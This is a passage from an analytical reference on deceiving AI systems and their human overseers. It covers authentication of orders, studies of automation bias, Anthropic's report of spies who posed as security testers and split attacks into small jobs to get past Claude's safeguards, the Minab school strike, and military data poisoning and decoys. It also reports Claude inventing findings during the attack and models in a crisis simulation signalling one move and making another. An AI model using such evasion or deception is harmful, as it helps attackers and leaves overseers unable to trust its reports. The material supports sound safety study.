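Signed orders would have helped in some of the earlier trials. The impostor who fooled Ash had no signing key, so requiring a signature would have stopped the attack in either channel. It would also have prevented the changes to Ash's rules, if the signature covered the rules themselves and not just the link to them.

In the lunar habitat, software outside the model could have refused to switch off life support without a signed order, whatever the agent had concluded about its task. But the trusted condition represents an attacker who has already got into a channel with authority. If that attacker also had the signing key, the order would be valid, and only the separate safety check could prevent the shutdown. No identity check would catch the game story in Vals AI's tests, because the person telling it really is the user.

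A signature is even less useful when the sender is honest but wrong. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that their proof shows only that the robot keeps to the mission the operator signed, not that the mission makes sense.

A calculation original to this reference shows roughly how much this matters. In the optimistic off-switch example, acting alone was worth 4 and asking was worth 8 − 12q, where q was the chance that an adversary reversed the human's answer before it reached the robot.

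Suppose the channel is perfectly secure, but with probability d someone has deceived the human into giving the wrong answer. Asking is then worth 8 − 12d. The formula is the same because the payoff depends only on whether the answer is wrong, not on whether the robot or the human was lied to. When d is above 1/3, the robot does better by ignoring a genuine order from its principal.

If both kinds of attack are possible and independent, the answer that reaches the robot is wrong when exactly one of them happens, which has probability

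q(1 − d) + d(1 − q)

When q and d are both 20%, this comes to 32%, and asking is worth 4.16, hardly better than acting alone. Perfect authentication reduces q to zero and raises the value of asking to 5.6. With an honest and well-informed human, asking would be worth 8. Authentication cannot recover the remaining 2.4, because that loss comes from what the human believes.

Authentication could do harm if it makes a machine too trusting. In two of Habdank's scripts, the agent's own instruments contradicted the lie, and would have done so even if the message had carried a valid signature. A better design would compare a signed order with the machine's own readings and report any conflict to the sender before acting. An agent told to shut down an empty habitat could reply that its readings show four people inside. This works only if the machine has evidence that the adversary hasn't also corrupted.

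The same condition applies to requiring a second person's approval. AuthGuard-R can require several signatures for a dangerous action, which protects against one stolen key or one dishonest employee. This protects against deception only if the second person has a different source of information, because two officers who have studied the same faked photograph will both sign.

In the hospital, an attacker who knows about AuthGuard-R would find it easier to deceive the operator by telephone than to put a notice on the wall. The attacker could claim to be a nurse and say that Station 101 has closed, and the operator would sign a new mission for Station 103. Both checks would succeed because the signature is valid and the route is safe, and the robot would take the medicine to the wrong station.

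## Experiments on the people who supervise AI

The robot in the off-switch game asks its human because the answer is informative. The answer becomes less informative if an attacker deceives the human or if the human approves whatever the robot recommends. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments to find out how often people defer to machines in this second way.

*Automation bias* means trusting a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants, and *algorithm aversion* means trusting it less. Both have contributed to deaths in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft and three people died, partly because crews relied on the automated settings by default. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the opposite error occurred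 in 1988, when the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. Each person gave an answer, received advice and could then switch answers. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. They compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners. Some of the advice was right, however, so switching does not by itself show bias.

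They argued that the public could stand in for military operators, because nobody had a reason to expect the two groups to perform this task differently. Kahn and colleagues put that to the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. For comparison, they took the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Both groups did the same experiment:

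1. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. They practised five times with no time limit, and learned after each attempt whether they were right.
3. In ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
4. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. It came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in training.
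5. They kept their answer or changed it.

The main analysis covers the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide. When the algorithm's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and trust in AI. The paper also gives these switches as shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, which makes the rates 3.9% and 9.0%.

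Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias and about equal in the two groups, at 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are misleading because they count every round in which the advice was right and the person didn't switch, which seems to include rounds in which the person already had the right answer. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so if the cadets' figure excluded those rounds, it would mean that they rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly by themselves, so in most of the rounds counted as aversion they probably agreed with the advice.

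The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as "extensively tested" (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in training (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact numbers.) Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. In real life it often would be, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An adversary who can attach a reassuring label to false advice would benefit from the same habit.

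The new study shows that the public can't stand in for the military, at least not for these cadets. It doesn't show that training made the difference, because the two groups differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, and the cadets were more often men and more often studying science or engineering. The researchers also surveyed them three years after the public, and chatbots became common in between. Background in AI, which mattered in the larger survey, did not predict who followed wrong advice here, although this analysis was smaller and didn't test for a nonlinear relationship. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

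### Advisers with instructions to mislead

The advice in the aircraft task was a single sentence that was wrong by chance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used language models that argued for false answers on purpose. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

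In one of the four experiments, 420 students received advice on four questions and then on a fifth, which they had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them, and it always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth. The experiment also varied whether students saw the correct answer after each question, and whether they had a conversation with the model or read only a one-line hint. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

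| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students saw the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust a bad adviser. Those who didn't see them trusted a bad adviser about as much as a good one, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. An earlier experiment, with questions people had been unsure about, gave the same result. Without feedback, advisers succeeded in 88–90% of cases, whether they had been right four times, half the time or never.

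Feedback also has a disadvantage, because the adviser did best after it had been right four times and the students could confirm it. An adversary could therefore have a compromised system give honest advice while the supervisor is checking, then lie about a decision that matters.

A supervisor who notices the errors may still misunderstand their cause. In the first experiment, people rated two explanations for the always-wrong adviser's behavior on a seven-point scale of likelihood. The average was 5.7 for honest mistakes and 5.9 for someone having told it to mislead them. An operator who can't tell a malfunction from an attack might send a hijacked system for repair when the right response is to disconnect it and look for the intruder.

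People may resist human liars better than AI ones. In the last experiment, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. The gap between truth and falsehood was smaller for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. A model may also need little skill to manipulate people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which an AI agent with a simple manipulative goal swayed decisions as effectively as one that used established psychological techniques.

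### What helps people catch wrong advice

Requiring an AI system to explain its advice can make people easier to mislead, because an explanation from a deceived or hostile system gives them more reasons to believe a falsehood. In the experiment with the 420 students, advisers that could argue their case succeeded 42% of the time on the fifth question, compared with 17% for hints alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of that advice didn't remove the effect.

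An independent check helps more, if people make one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that people may not notice that they have stopped checking.

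The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases experts abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and led experts to give more weight to the AI's estimate. The aircraft task doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, because its harder rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft people could see.

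Experience reduces the harm from wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

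### Human errors that follow the machine's

These results conflict with an assumption in the off-switch game. For its noisily rational human, the chance of a mistake depends only on how good or bad the action is, not on what the machine recommends. If that were true of the radiologists, they would have read similar mammograms about equally well whether the machine was right or wrong. Instead, their errors were *correlated* with the machine's, meaning they were more likely to be wrong when it was wrong. Research on attacks often makes the same assumption. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, observe that most of the few studies that include humans treat the human and the machine as independent.

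A new calculation shows why this matters. In the optimistic off-switch example, where a good action is worth +10 and a bad one −20, acting at once was worth 4 and asking a perfect human 8. Suppose the human approves the robot's proposal without real scrutiny a fraction c of the time, and otherwise judges correctly. Asking is then worth

8(1 − c) + 4c = 8 − 4c

This never falls below 4, so, unlike with reversed answers, the robot never has a reason to bypass the human.

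Now suppose an adversary has fooled the robot's sensors, so that half of its proposals are bad, while the robot still believes that only a fifth are. The real value of asking becomes

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × c × 20 = 5 − 10c

If a human checks every proposal properly, they stop all the bad ones, and asking is worth 5. If the human goes along with the robot half the time, asking is worth 0, the same as leaving the robot switched off, although the robot expects 6. If the human goes along more often than that, the robot does harm on average, even though it defers to the human every time. The off-switch theorem concerns whether a machine will ask, so it does not rule out this harm.

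The fraction c also includes cases where a supervisor checks carefully but relies on the same forged photograph as the machine. A supervisor's honest first impression can also be a weakness. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which experts became more attached to their own mistaken estimates when AI advice happened to repeat them. An adversary who knows what a commander expects to see could make the machine report it.

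### From a survey to combat

In some experiments closer to combat, people followed bad advice even when they took the task seriously. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people tried to tell enemy fighters from civilians in images, with advice from a robot. The researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real. According to *Study*, a UC Merced article about the work, about 70% of participants' first choices were right, but after unreliable advice from the robot this fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

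*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by the Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, found no such effect in simpler scenes. People decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield situations, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels made no significant difference when people felt confident in what they could see for themselves. This fits the other experiments, in which people who were surer of their answers, or had done better in practice, were harder to sway. The result gives little reassurance about operators who see the battlefield only through the machine's sensors.

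These participants faced no enemy and could not kill anyone by mistake. Real danger might make people more careful, or too tired and frightened to check. The aircraft task also probably makes automation bias look rarer than it is in military work. People committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and the survey reminded them of that answer before their final choice. An operator who sees the machine's recommendation first has no independent judgement to return to. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with systems that are consistently accurate.

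The task also covered only errors in which people followed wrong advice. It couldn't measure the error an enemy hiding from the machine would want, in which the machine raises no alarm and the operator therefore does nothing. Results for one kind of system may not apply to another. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about military AI in general, which ranges from software that recommends targets to software that plans logistics.

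Organizations can produce the same failures even when no individual is biased. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. A well-trained officer who would have caught the error when answering a survey might then approve the strike to comply with the rules.

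## Incident reports: a false cover story and an outdated target file

Two recent events show how false and outdated information can cause harm outside the laboratory. In 2025, spies lied to an AI system about what their work was for, and it helped them break into computer networks. In 2026, a missile killed scores of children at a school in Iran, apparently because US military records still listed the building as part of a naval base.

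Incident reports can prove that something happens in practice, but not how often. Nobody can count the attacks that go unnoticed, and the organizations that know most about an incident usually decide what the public learns. Anthropic, whose model the spies used, published the main account of the cover-story incident. Much of the public account of the target-file incident comes from unnamed officials.

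### Spies who claimed to be testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the spying to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

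Companies often pay outsiders to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with this kind of defensive test. Their software then split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several instances of Claude Code. Each job looked legitimate by itself. An attack went roughly like this:

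1. A human chose the target.
2. Claude mapped the target's network, found a weakness and wrote code to exploit it.
3. A human reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude entered the network and, with human approval, collected credentials and tested what each one could open.
5. Claude searched the databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence.
6. A human made the final decision about what to steal.

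Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain what counts as a unit of work. In its example break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes, so Claude's share of the time was at least 85%. But the humans chose the targets and decided when to break in and what to take.

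Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The cover story worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified the affected organizations. Anthropic does not report that Claude ever recognized the story as false.

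Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic named no victims and did not explain why it blamed China. It also left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that security companies usually publish so that others can look for the same intruders. Security researchers complained about these gaps, and some doubted how much Claude had done by itself. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica in November 2025 that it was hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected its first public summary, in which it had reported thousands of requests per second. The attack actually involved thousands of requests, often several per second.

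Anthropic sells Claude, and its report recommends AI for cyber defence, so it has an interest in making the model look capable. The cover story is probably the most reliable part of the account, because Anthropic could read what the operators wrote to Claude and had little to gain by admitting that the lie worked. Outsiders have much less reason to trust the 80–90% figure or the attribution to China.

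### How small steps add up

A network scan looks the same whether or not the network's owner has agreed to it. The owner's consent makes it legitimate, and Claude had only the operators' word that the owner had consented. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant had the same problem.

Splitting the attack into small jobs made the lie harder to detect. In an example invented for this reference, one in 100 customers who ask for help with security testing is an attacker, and an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as an honest tester to make each request. A single request raises the probability that the customer is an attacker from 1% to 1.2%, so a model that judges every request separately will keep helping. Taken together, 20 requests raise the probability to 28%, and 30 raise it to 71%. If the attacker spreads those 30 requests over ten sessions of three, a model that sees only one session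 would estimate the probability at 1.7%.

Real requests aren't independent evidence, so suspicion should usually grow more slowly than this. If honest testers make exactly the same requests as attackers, even a complete history of requests is no help in telling them apart. But a developer can see patterns across sessions and accounts that a single instance of its model can't, which fits how Anthropic caught the group.

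Deferring to a human gave no protection, because the humans who approved each stage were the attackers. A machine that was unsure what its users wanted and stopped to ask them would have received another lie. Asking the network's owner would have been more useful. Website owners already prove they control a site by publishing a code on it, and a developer could require similar proof before its model attacks a network. This rule would not stop someone who asks the model only to write the attack tools and then runs them elsewhere.

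The method has spread since 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes similar operations by every class of cyberattacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one case, an Iranian actor used Claude to build malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the actor broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for those smaller tasks.

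Other actors also lied about who they were or what they were making. One user in China, who was working on a system to intercept torpedoes, posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector. A group in Yemen hid the purpose of its missile-guidance software and split the work across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

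### Iranian targeting handbooks

The September document also describes an actor with links to Iran who used Claude to develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. The actor built software with Claude's help to track naval positions from public information, and used it to compile handbooks. The material included:

- names of US personnel, taken from captions on public military photographs;
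- identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast;
- scripts for searching commercial satellite images;
- a list of public websites that revealed US naval movements.

The actor also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in satellite terminals and other equipment on ships. Anthropic banned the account and passed information to government authorities.

Later accounts have broadened the claim. In *The Data Is the Target* (2026), Probasco and Sam Bresnick cite Anthropic's document and write that Iran reportedly used commercial AI models "to find and target U.S. bases". Anthropic's description mentions naval forces, not bases, and Claude is the only commercial model it names. It links the actor to Iran but doesn't identify a government body or report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack.

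Anthropic doesn't say whether this actor lied to Claude either, so the case is weaker evidence about deception than the spying campaign. It does show that collecting material can make it dangerous. A photo caption that names a sailor is harmless, but a handbook that combines many such captions with ship movements and satellite images could help someone plan an attack.

### The strike on the Minab school

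On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in the southern city of Minab. The navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses other buildings on the same block, which the legal website Just Security describes as a lawful military target.

The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two US officials who said that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the Minab school strike. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) cites an official who said the same. President Trump disputes this, and Sky News' *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe* (2026) quotes him saying "I don't think it was us". He had earlier claimed, without evidence, that Iran had Tomahawks, the US cruise missiles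 used in the strike according to the reported findings.

Published death tolls for the school strike differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives more than 150, while Bowman and colleagues give at least 165. Iranian authorities put the toll at 175 or more, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Iranian state media reported the highest count, 182 deaths (168 children and 14 teachers), as cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

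Other counts of the children are lower. AP (2026) reports that the strike killed more than 100 children. So does *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) by Airwars, a research group that records victims' names and ages. In July, a U.S. Senate letter (2026) cited reports of about 120 children among at least 175 dead. That total is close to the Iranian one, but it implies that at least 55 or so of the dead were adults, compared with 14 in the state media's count.

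### A record that nobody corrected

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the naval base as a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, but the US target record did not change. Human Rights Watch cites New York Times reporting that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

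At least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. The analyst flagged it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

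Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. In another U.S. Senate letter (2026), a senator complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" despite the analyst's concerns. If each review relied on the same old record, the reviews added little evidence.

Suppose, as another invented example, that 1% of the buildings on a target list change from military to civilian use each year. A record that nobody has checked for 13 years then has a 12% chance of being wrong. Reviewing the same file five more times doesn't change that chance, because the file reads the same whether or not the building has changed. If a fresh inspection that detects 90% of such changes finds none, the chance falls to 1.4%.

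But a recent photograph alone might not have been enough. The imagery was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, so it should have shown the fence that was already visible in 2016. Albergotti reports that reviewers who did not compare recent photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

Officials also had more general warnings. The New Arab relates a CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment. Both this account and the story of the analyst's note could be true, since a note about the school could have been stuck in the wrong system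 while general warnings about old data reached senior officials. It is unclear whether anyone who saw those warnings connected them with the school.

Target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine, was another opportunity to catch the mistake. It checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder found it unclear whether the review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

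Human Rights Watch argues that the strike was not a blameless mistake, because the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so the correct information was not hard to find.

The military believed something false about the school because information in the target database was out of date and the people who relied on it did not check it. No adversary is reported to have planted the error.

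### What part AI played

Accounts of AI's role differ, partly because they describe different stages of the work. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence so that staff can plan strikes in one program. Albergotti reports that Maven uses language models such as Claude to scan and summarize documents, and can also suggest targets.

The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report, describes Maven and Claude as central to a campaign that struck 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The Decoder makes a stronger claim, that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A Reuters article, reproduced in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Iran* (2026), cites a source who said the Pentagon had used Claude in the attack, but Reuters could not determine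 how.

Albergotti's sources blame human analysts for the school strike. They think the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the US had compiled over decades, while the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Some of the sources are former officers describing how such lists normally work, so their account doesn't establish what happened here, but it fits the outdated record and the analyst's 2019 note. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that Maven or Claude selected the school.

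Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have compared the images closely or searched the internet. This is possible, and some targeting experts want software to check target lists against public services such as Google Maps. But a model that relied only on the target database would have read the same false entry. Access to a photograph doesn't guarantee a better answer either, since in Vals AI's later tests with satellite images of the site, Claude Opus 5.5 usually marked the school as a target even without the game story.

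Even if AI didn't choose the school, it may have contributed by helping the military attack more targets than its staff could properly check. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If re-checking each target took an hour, checking them all would take 125 eight-hour shifts. That explanation would fit CNN's account of officials who put speed first. But the military had drawn up much of its list long before the war, and the analyst had flagged the school seven years earlier, so a lack of time in the final days can't be the whole explanation.

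Automation bias is also possible, but only if officers trusted a machine's recommendation about the school, and there is no public evidence that they received one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told Albergotti that there will be a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, which makes the command responsible whatever software it used.

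### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon's final report could settle much of this, but the public has not seen it. Top officials said they had assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers said the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official said the report was delayed because the failures went back years, involved several layers, and needed further examination, Egypt Independent reported.

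In May, the head of Central Command said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, when senators demanded the findings, a Pentagon official still called it "ongoing". Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from October that the document had been nearly finished for months. Advisers to Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had told staff that it would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest. By early December, there was no sign of a public release.

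*Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from Iranian state television's Press TV, cites officials involved in the inquiry as saying that the US knew within hours that it was responsible. Press TV has an obvious interest in blaming the US, but AP also reports that the military had evidence almost immediately. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened.

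### A lie about purpose and an outdated fact

Claude had mostly accurate information about the networks it attacked, but its operators had lied about why it was attacking them. At Minab, by the reported account, the purpose was clear and the orders were genuine, but the military was wrong about the building. Human approval didn't prevent the harm in either case, because the people approving Claude's work wanted it and the officers approving the strike apparently relied on the same false record as everyone else.

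Authentication would have helped little in either case. A password or signature could confirm that the operators controlled their accounts, but not that the targets had agreed to a test. The outdated record did come from the Defense Intelligence Agency, so it would have passed a check on its source. Useful evidence had to come from other sources, such as the network's owner or a recent inspection of the school.

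If Claude had asked for a contract or a letter of consent, operators who had lied about their employer could have invented that too. The false entry about the school would have been easier to expose, because nobody was defending it. A simple internet search could have been enough, but someone had to think of searching. Anthropic caught the spies because their attack produced an unusual amount of activity, whereas an outdated record looks like all the others in the database.

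An enemy that learned which records were out of date could exploit them without forging anything. For example, it could move its headquarters into a building that the attacker's target database still lists as a school, and that listing would protect the headquarters from attack.

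## Military deception aimed at machines

According to public accounts, no enemy planted the false record behind the Minab strike. But armed forces are preparing to plant errors in each other's AI systems, and some discuss it openly. Evidence that these plans work is much harder to find than the plans themselves, because a deception lasts longest when its victim doesn't know about it.

### Chinese plans for "counter-AI warfare"

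Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* summarizes what China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has published about fighting an opponent that uses AI. PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, divides the opponent's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and argues for attacking all three at once:

- Attacks on data change what the system sees or learns from. Troops give vehicles false radar, heat and visual signatures, or slip corrupted examples into the opponent's data.
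- Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weak spots, so that it misidentifies things or wastes time.
- Attacks on computing power destroy data centres and communication links, or swamp them with electronic noise.

Checking who sent an order would not stop the false signatures, which give false information about the world, or the corrupted examples, which are data poisoning. In laboratory experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model, but a military attacker would also have to get them into data the enemy is trying to protect.

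Chinese units rehearse some of these deceptions. In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Red force set out decoy guns and false signatures of troops, and the Blue force's AI-assisted targeting mistook them for real ones. Blue seemed to have destroyed Red's artillery, but firing gave away its own positions, and it lost more than half of its firing units.

The article's most concrete case is this exercise, as explained by the commander who won it. The account leaves out how Blue's software worked and whether human observers would have spotted the decoys. Chinese companies also advertise inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, camouflage against several kinds of sensor, and equipment that generates false radar targets. These product claims are even weaker evidence, because they show only that the companies hope to sell such equipment.

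PLA writers also worry about their own machines. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added a mix of real and fake targets to its drills. PLA Daily has warned commanders against depending on technology, and recommends war games in which officers practise spotting and overruling bad AI advice. Some experimental evidence supports this. Students who received advice from language models learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they could see the correct answers.

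### Ukraine and the target of a deception

Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, describe a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones first dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices where there were no soldiers. Dozens of ground robots, supported by drones, then attacked where the Russians weren't expecting it. They took a section of trench without any human crossing the line.

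This was real combat, but the machines were meant to deceive people. Ryan and Singer add that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on lessons from Ukraine have explored deception. Neither Lyptsi nor Zhurihe shows a decoy fooling an AI system in war. This may still have happened without being reported, because US doctrine requires planners to tell as few people as possible about a deception, and other armies presumably do the same.

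Under that doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarize it, planners should target the enemy's decision maker. The enemy's sensors are normally just a way to get a false story to that person, and the story has to lead to a particular decision. Chinese writing on counter-AI warfare treats the machine itself as a target. The difference shrinks as software takes over more of the decision, because anyone who fools a program also fools an officer who approves whatever it recommends.

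Ryan and Singer also distinguish between making an enemy less certain and making it certain of the wrong thing. If a machine asks its human supervisors whenever it is unsure, confusing evidence makes it ask more questions, which could overwhelm them but at least involves them. Convincing false evidence gives the machine no reason to ask. KataGo was similarly confident for most of the games it lost.

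NATO doctrine advises planners to reinforce what an enemy already believes, because that is easier than changing it. Planners have to guess what a human commander believes, but if the enemy uses a commercial model, they can buy access to the same model and test which conclusions it tends to produce.

### Data as a target

*Decision-support systems* are programs that analyse information and recommend actions to a human decision-maker. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco and Sam Bresnick name the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting them. They argue that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy.

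The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly poison the data that adversaries use to train military AI, but it doesn't document any such operation. The Atlantic Council's *Information fires* (2026) makes a broader case for working against an opponent's sensing, communications and targeting before a war begins, though it isn't specific to AI.

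Probasco and Bresnick also think the implications for civilian uses of data could be profound. The Iran-linked actor in Anthropic's September report compiled its naval handbooks partly from the identifiers that ships broadcast. A navy could try to protect itself by filling such sources with errors, but merchant ships rely on some of the same information to avoid collisions.

An enemy can also attack the computers without deceiving anyone. OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, discusses Ukrainian attacks on data centres owned by the Russian technology company Yandex, and expects both sides in future conflicts to attack such sites. These attacks are better documented than the data poisoning that military writers propose.

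### Language models as rival leaders

Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports a warning from a US Special Operations leader. One way deception could lead to war is by causing an AI adviser to misjudge a rival. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how language models judge each other by having them lead two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn:

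1. Each model assessed the situation, including how honest its rival had been.
2. It predicted the rival's next move.
3. It chose a public signal of what it would do, and then an action, which could be different.
4. The simulation carried out both actions at once. Occasionally it replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that this was an accident.

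Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled 72–75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. Claude's honesty varied with how far it escalated:

| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More extreme than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on the scale | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Part of the pattern may come from sorting the turns by action. Few possible signals are more extreme than a very extreme action, and few are milder than a very mild one, so even a player who signalled at random would show some of the pattern. The drop in matching signals, from 84% to 27% and 40%, is harder to explain this way.

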